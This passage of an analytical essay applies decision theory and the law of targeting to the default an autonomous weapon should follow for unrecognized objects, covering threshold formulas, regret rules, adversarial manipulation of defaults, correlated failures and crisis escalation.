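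A wide range of possible values for p makes the choice difficult only when the range includes the threshold for firing. If p is between 0.2 and 0.9, the ship should hold fire on the possible airliner, whose threshold of 0.94 is above the whole range, and fire at the possible decoy, whose threshold of 0.11 is below it. But if p could be anything from 0.2 to 0.97, holding fire on the possible airliner is better if p is below 0.94, and firing is better if p is above it. Manski shows that a doctor in this position cannot maximize expected welfare, because the best treatment depends on what the doctor does not know.

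The losses can be uncertain too. An unidentified object might carry one person or 290. If F could be anything from 1 to 261 while M stays at 16, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.94, so even a precise p of 0.6 would not settle whether to fire.

Since the weapon has to do something, designers could choose a single best guess for p and apply the formula. This is reasonable if the guess has some basis, such as last year's traffic over the same water. But for an object nobody has imagined, two honest engineers could choose 0.3 and 0.97, and the ship's response to a possible airliner would depend on which of them wrote the software.

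Using a classifier's score as p in the formula does not solve the problem. Dominitz and Manski found that a threshold that is best with a correct prediction model can be poor with an incorrect one. In their computations, incorrect models often did nearly as well as correct ones if the threshold was well chosen and the true probability never fell as the observed characteristic rose. Designers could perhaps make a similar assumption for familiar objects in bad weather, that a higher score never goes with a lower true probability. The assumption is risky for new objects, since the ultralight scored higher as an attack drone than some real drones would.

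### Worst-case and regret rules

Decision theorists have proposed rules that do not need a single value of p. The worst-case rule, also called maximin, picks the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where an option's regret for a given p is how much worse it does than the best option for that p. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they agree only in special cases.

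If p lies between a low value L and a high value H, the worst expected loss from firing is (1 − L)F and the worst from holding fire is HM. The regret rule turns out to be even simpler when the range includes the threshold, because it fires if the midpoint of the range, (L + H)/2, is above F/(F + M). The table applies both rules to the ship:

| The object may be | Range of p | Worst expected loss: fire / hold | Worst-case rule | Largest regret: fire / hold | Regret rule |
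|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An airliner | 0 to 1 | 261 / 16 | Hold | 261 / 16 | Hold |
| An airliner | 0.92 to 1 | 20.9 / 16 | Hold | 6.2 / 16 | Fire |
| A decoy | 0 to 1 | 2 / 16 | Fire | 2 / 16 | Fire |
| A decoy | 0 to 0.2 | 2 / 3.2 | Fire | 2 / 1.6 | Hold |

When p could be anything from 0 to 1, both rules require holding fire if F is larger than M and firing if M is larger than F. They therefore support "when in doubt, hold fire" only if killing the wrong people would be worse than failing to stop the attack.

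The two rules can disagree when the range is narrower. If p is at least 0.92 for the possible airliner, the worst-case rule still holds fire, because the worst case is 20.9 for firing and 16 for holding fire. The regret rule fires, because holding fire could turn out to be 16 worse than firing, while firing could turn out to be at most 6.2 worse than holding fire. This is a good argument for the regret rule in medicine, but with a weapon it means accepting up to an 8 percent chance that the target is an airliner, which many people would refuse to do regardless of the regret.

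Choosing at random can reduce the largest regret further, according to Manski's calculations. If p could be anything from 0 to 1 for the possible airliner, the best random rule is to fire about 6 percent of the time, which lowers the largest regret from 16 to 15.1. A ship that followed this rule would fire at about one in 17 unidentified objects, even if every one of them was an airliner. It is hard to imagine a navy or a court accepting that for so small an improvement.

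Manski cautions that when neither option is at least as good as the other in every possible state, nobody can call either one optimal, only reasonable. The rules also assume that somebody has listed all the possible states. A list for the ship might include a missile, an airliner and a decoy but leave out a medical drone carrying blood to another ship. The values of F would then be wrong, and no range of p could correct the error.

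### Always holding fire

The simplest policy is for every autonomous weapon to hold fire on anything it does not recognize. The best reason for this policy comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, although he does not argue that every weapon should follow it. He expects that robots may one day behave better than soldiers, partly because they "do not need to protect themselves" when they are unsure of a target. A commander can sacrifice a robot, so it does not need to shoot first.

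The argument has three steps:

1. A soldier who is unsure about a target may shoot out of fear of being killed.
2. A machine has no life to lose, so little is lost if it waits and the enemy destroys it.
3. Armed machines should therefore hold fire whenever they are unsure.

The second step is sound for a robot working alone. If planners value the robot at a hundredth of a life and the unknown object may be one civilian, the threshold is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. But the gun at the base guards a barracks, so its own survival hardly matters to the calculation, and M is the number of people an attack drone would kill if the gun did nothing. Sacrificing an uncrewed machine can also lead to deaths later, for example if a fleet relied on the radar boat to warn it of incoming missiles.

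Supporters of holding fire can add that the system will often get another chance to fire. Suppose a search munition finds what may be a rocket launcher. A real launcher that escapes would kill ten people, and a mistaken strike would kill five. Firing causes fewer expected deaths only if the probability that the object is a launcher exceeds 5/15, or 0.33. If there is an 80 percent chance of finding the launcher again before it fires, the expected loss from letting it go falls from ten deaths to two, and the threshold rises to 5/7, or 0.71. This is a strong argument for holding fire during a search, but it does not apply to a ship whose attacker will arrive in 20 seconds.

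Expendable machines have another advantage that also applies to defence. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood reports that supporters of these weapons argue robots can take more risks to protect innocent people, or gather more information before using deadly force. When the ultralight is 3 kilometres away and approaching at 25 metres per second, the base could send a small camera drone towards it at 50 metres per second. They would meet after 40 seconds, 2 kilometres from the base, leaving 80 seconds to act on the pictures. Risking a cheap drone to get a better estimate of p is much better than choosing a default from a bad estimate.

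Arkin also hopes that robots will not distort contradictory information the way stressed people do, as the crew of the Vincennes may have done. But he lists distinguishing combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remained.

### Setting the default by mission

The ship's two thresholds, 0.94 and 0.11, are a strong argument against a universal default. Work, the former deputy secretary of defense, similarly thinks commanders should fit human supervision to the time, place and expected use of each weapon. He does not discuss defaults for unrecognized inputs, but the same reasoning applies to them, so a search munition and a ship's gun could have opposite defaults.

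Such a policy needs people to estimate M, F and the range of p before the mission, and those estimates must stay roughly right, which is harder. The ship met the possible airliner and the possible decoy an hour apart on the same mission, so a single default would have been wrong for one of them. If the ship always held fire and p for the possible decoy were 0.5, it would accept an expected loss of 8 to avoid a loss of 1. If it always fired, it would accept an expected loss of 130.5 from the possible airliner to avoid a loss of 8.

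The default probably works better if it depends on conditions that sensors can check without identifying the object. For example, the ship might hold fire on anything large enough to carry people, unless the object is moving too fast or too slowly to be an airliner, and fire at small objects that come within 5 kilometres. These conditions can fail too, since a large attack drone can be the size of a light aircraft, but they use information about F that the word "mission" leaves out.

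The people who choose the default also have a stake in it. A ship's captain knows the sailors whose deaths make up M but will probably never meet the passengers whose deaths make up F. Work wants anyone who authorizes such a weapon to have enough information about its performance, the target and the surroundings, including whether noncombatants are present. He adds that when a step in an attack is significantly uncertain, people must take responsibility for the range of outcomes. He is right, but taking responsibility afterward won't correct a biased estimate. Someone outside the crew, such as a civil aviation authority, could supply the local air traffic figures.

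### Not fielding the weapon

Sometimes no default is acceptable. For example, a gun might guard a camp of 500 soldiers beside a busy airfield for light aircraft. Attack drones fly at the same height and speed as the light aircraft, and both appear about 15 seconds before they reach the camp. Holding fire would kill many soldiers, firing would kill many pilots, and nobody would have time to confirm the target. A third position is that the army should not use the gun in automatic mode there.

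The ICRC's 2021 position is close to this. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, quotes its statement that unpredictable autonomous weapons "should be expressly ruled out", meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. But a predictable weapon can still have an unacceptable default. A gun that fires at everything slow and low is easy to predict and would be a disaster beside the airfield. The ICRC's test would exclude weapons whose response to new objects is unknown, but a further test is needed for weapons whose response is known and bad.

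Blanchard and colleagues object that predictability comes in degrees, so a ban has to set a threshold. They add that a highly unpredictable weapon, or part of one, might be acceptable if its actual impact is negligible. They propose assessing the hazard together with who is exposed, how vulnerable they are, and which protections are in place, such as geographical limits, remote deactivation and time limits. A fairly reliable gun beside an airfield could fail an assessment that an erratic one on an empty sea range could pass.

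They also want the limits to depend partly on how much risk a community is willing to accept, but admit that it is hard to say who belongs to that community. This is a serious gap for unrecognized inputs. When the army decides how much risk to accept, officers represent the soldiers in the camp, but nobody represents a pilot passing through from another country.

Not fielding a weapon also has consequences, which depend on what replaces it. The Pentagon could decline to field the LOCAAS search missile because it had other ways to attack launchers. If the camp has no other defence, removing the gun means holding fire on every drone, including those the gun would have recognized. Work thinks strict supervision rules could similarly push commanders towards unguided weapons that do more damage to bystanders. The case for not fielding the gun is therefore strongest where the army has a reasonable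 alternative, such as moving the camp, closing the airfield or putting a crew with binoculars on a manually fired gun.

### Enemies who learn the default

The threshold rule works only if p does not depend on the default, and an enemy who learns the default can change p. Suppose 20 unfamiliar objects approach the base each month and two of them are hostile, so p is 0.1. If F and M are equal, the threshold is 0.5 and the gun should hold fire. Suppose the enemy learns this and sends 30 more attack drones a month, disguised so that the system does not recognize them. Now 32 of 50 unfamiliar objects are hostile, p is 0.64, and holding fire is the worse choice.

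If the base switches its default to firing, the enemy can send cheap balloons until the gun runs out of ammunition. Scharre calls this kind of manipulation "behavioral hacking" and notes that an attacker needs no access to the software, only the ability to predict what the system will do.

Keeping the default secret helps until the enemy has watched the gun for a few nights. Changing it from time to time also helps. Some randomness might too, and it is more useful against an opponent who adapts than it was in the case of the ship and the possible airliner. Randomness conflicts with the demand for predictable weapons, but perhaps the two can be reconciled. A base could vary how long the gun waits or the distance at which it engages, and tell its own pilots to stay outside the largest distance. Friendly aircraft would then avoid the uncertainty that the enemy faces, but a civilian who had not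 received the warning would not.

### Identical systems failing together

Copying a default to many weapons also copies any mistake in it. Suppose 100 bases each have a gun with a 1 percent chance of firing at a particular kind of civilian aircraft. If the guns fail independently and each meets one such aircraft, the expected number of wrongful shots is one, and the chance of five or more is about 0.3 percent. If the fault is instead in software that all the guns run, there is a 99 percent chance that none fires and a 1 percent chance that all 100 do. The expected number is still one, so the threshold rule gives the same answer in both cases.

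The difference matters if 100 shootings on one day would be more than 100 times as bad as one. This seems likely, since that many could ground civil aviation across a country or destroy an ally's air force. Scharre argues that people offer some protection against this because they make different mistakes, so thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same one at once. He advises militaries to consider the total damage that all weapons of one type could do if they failed together.

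Holding fire can fail in the same way. If the software at all 100 bases holds fire because it doesn't recognize a new attack drone, one successful attack shows the enemy how to hit the rest.

Manski recommends diversification when a planner can give different treatments to different people, because it limits the damage from choosing the wrong one for everybody. An army could likewise use two independently built classifiers, each at half of its bases, so that a fault in one would affect 50 guns instead of 100. The army would have to pay for and test two systems, and the protection would be weaker if both suppliers had trained on the same images. A cap on the number of engagements is cheaper and would at least stop each gun from repeating the mistake all day.

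### Firing in a crisis

Before a war has started, a mistaken shot can lead to far more deaths than those in the target. Suppose the ship meets the possible decoy during a standoff between two countries, and the object might also be an unarmed surveillance drone. If shooting down a drone carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting a war that kills 100,000 people, it adds 100 expected deaths to F. The threshold rises from 0.11 to 102/118, or 0.86.

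A captain could answer that letting an attacker hit the ship might start a war too. If that risk is equally large, M also rises by 100, and the threshold falls back to 102/218, or 0.47. These probabilities of war are guesses, and small changes in them outweigh everything the sensors measure. They are also political judgments that neither a contractor nor a captain is well placed to make, so a government should probably set the peacetime default.

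Scharre worries particularly that an armed drone patrolling during a crisis might fire at a target that would be legitimate in wartime, even though nobody has decided to start a war. An accurate classifier would not prevent this, because the drone would have identified the target correctly.

One example of restraint comes from September 26, 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a first strike would involve more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov had no better sensor than the machine, but he knew what an attack ought to look like. An automatic system could include a rule like "treat small first strikes as errors", but only if somebody had thought of it beforehand.

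Scharre also compares armed drones to automated trading programs, which worsened a sudden fall in American share prices in May 2010. Regulators later added circuit breakers that halt trading when prices drop too fast. Two hostile navies have no regulator to stop their weapons from responding to each other, so each would have to build in its own pauses, and the side that paused first might be hit.

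### Lives that the law does not let planners trade

The threshold rule gives a civilian's death the same weight as a sailor's. Suppose the unknown object near the ship is either an armed drone or an ultralight with one civilian pilot. M is 16 and F is 1, so the ship would fire once p exceeds 1/17, or about 0.06. It would shoot at an object that was about 94 percent likely to be the ultralight, because firing would be expected to save more sailors than it killed civilians.

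The law of targeting does not permit this, because a civilian pilot does not become a military objective, however many sailors are in danger. Proportionality lets commanders weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage only when the civilians are bystanders to an attack on a lawful target. The possible decoy, by contrast, was a military object whether it was an armed drone or an enemy decoy, so the low threshold of 0.11 did not weaken protection for civilians.

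Giving civilian deaths more weight does not solve the problem. Blanchard and colleagues note that armed conflict involves different risk thresholds for combatants and noncombatants. But if planners counted each civilian death as three military deaths, the threshold for the ultralight would rise only to 3/19, or 0.16. They would have to count each civilian death as 144 military deaths to raise the threshold to 0.9.

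The law therefore works better as a limit on the calculation than as a number inside it. Designers could set a minimum value of p for any object that might carry civilians, however large M is, and use the formula only above that minimum. Work writes that the law does not allow weapons to make legal determinations, so a commander must still judge whether the minimum is high enough for the time and place.

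Requiring a minimum certainty before firing also puts the people on the ship at risk. If the minimum is 0.9 and the object has an 80 percent chance of being an armed drone, the ship holds fire and accepts an expected loss of 12.8 sailors to avoid an expected loss of 0.2 civilians. Some officers would find that impossible to defend to their crews. Lawyers who accept a lower standard of certainty would let the ship fire if it had already used the available time to look, call and warn.
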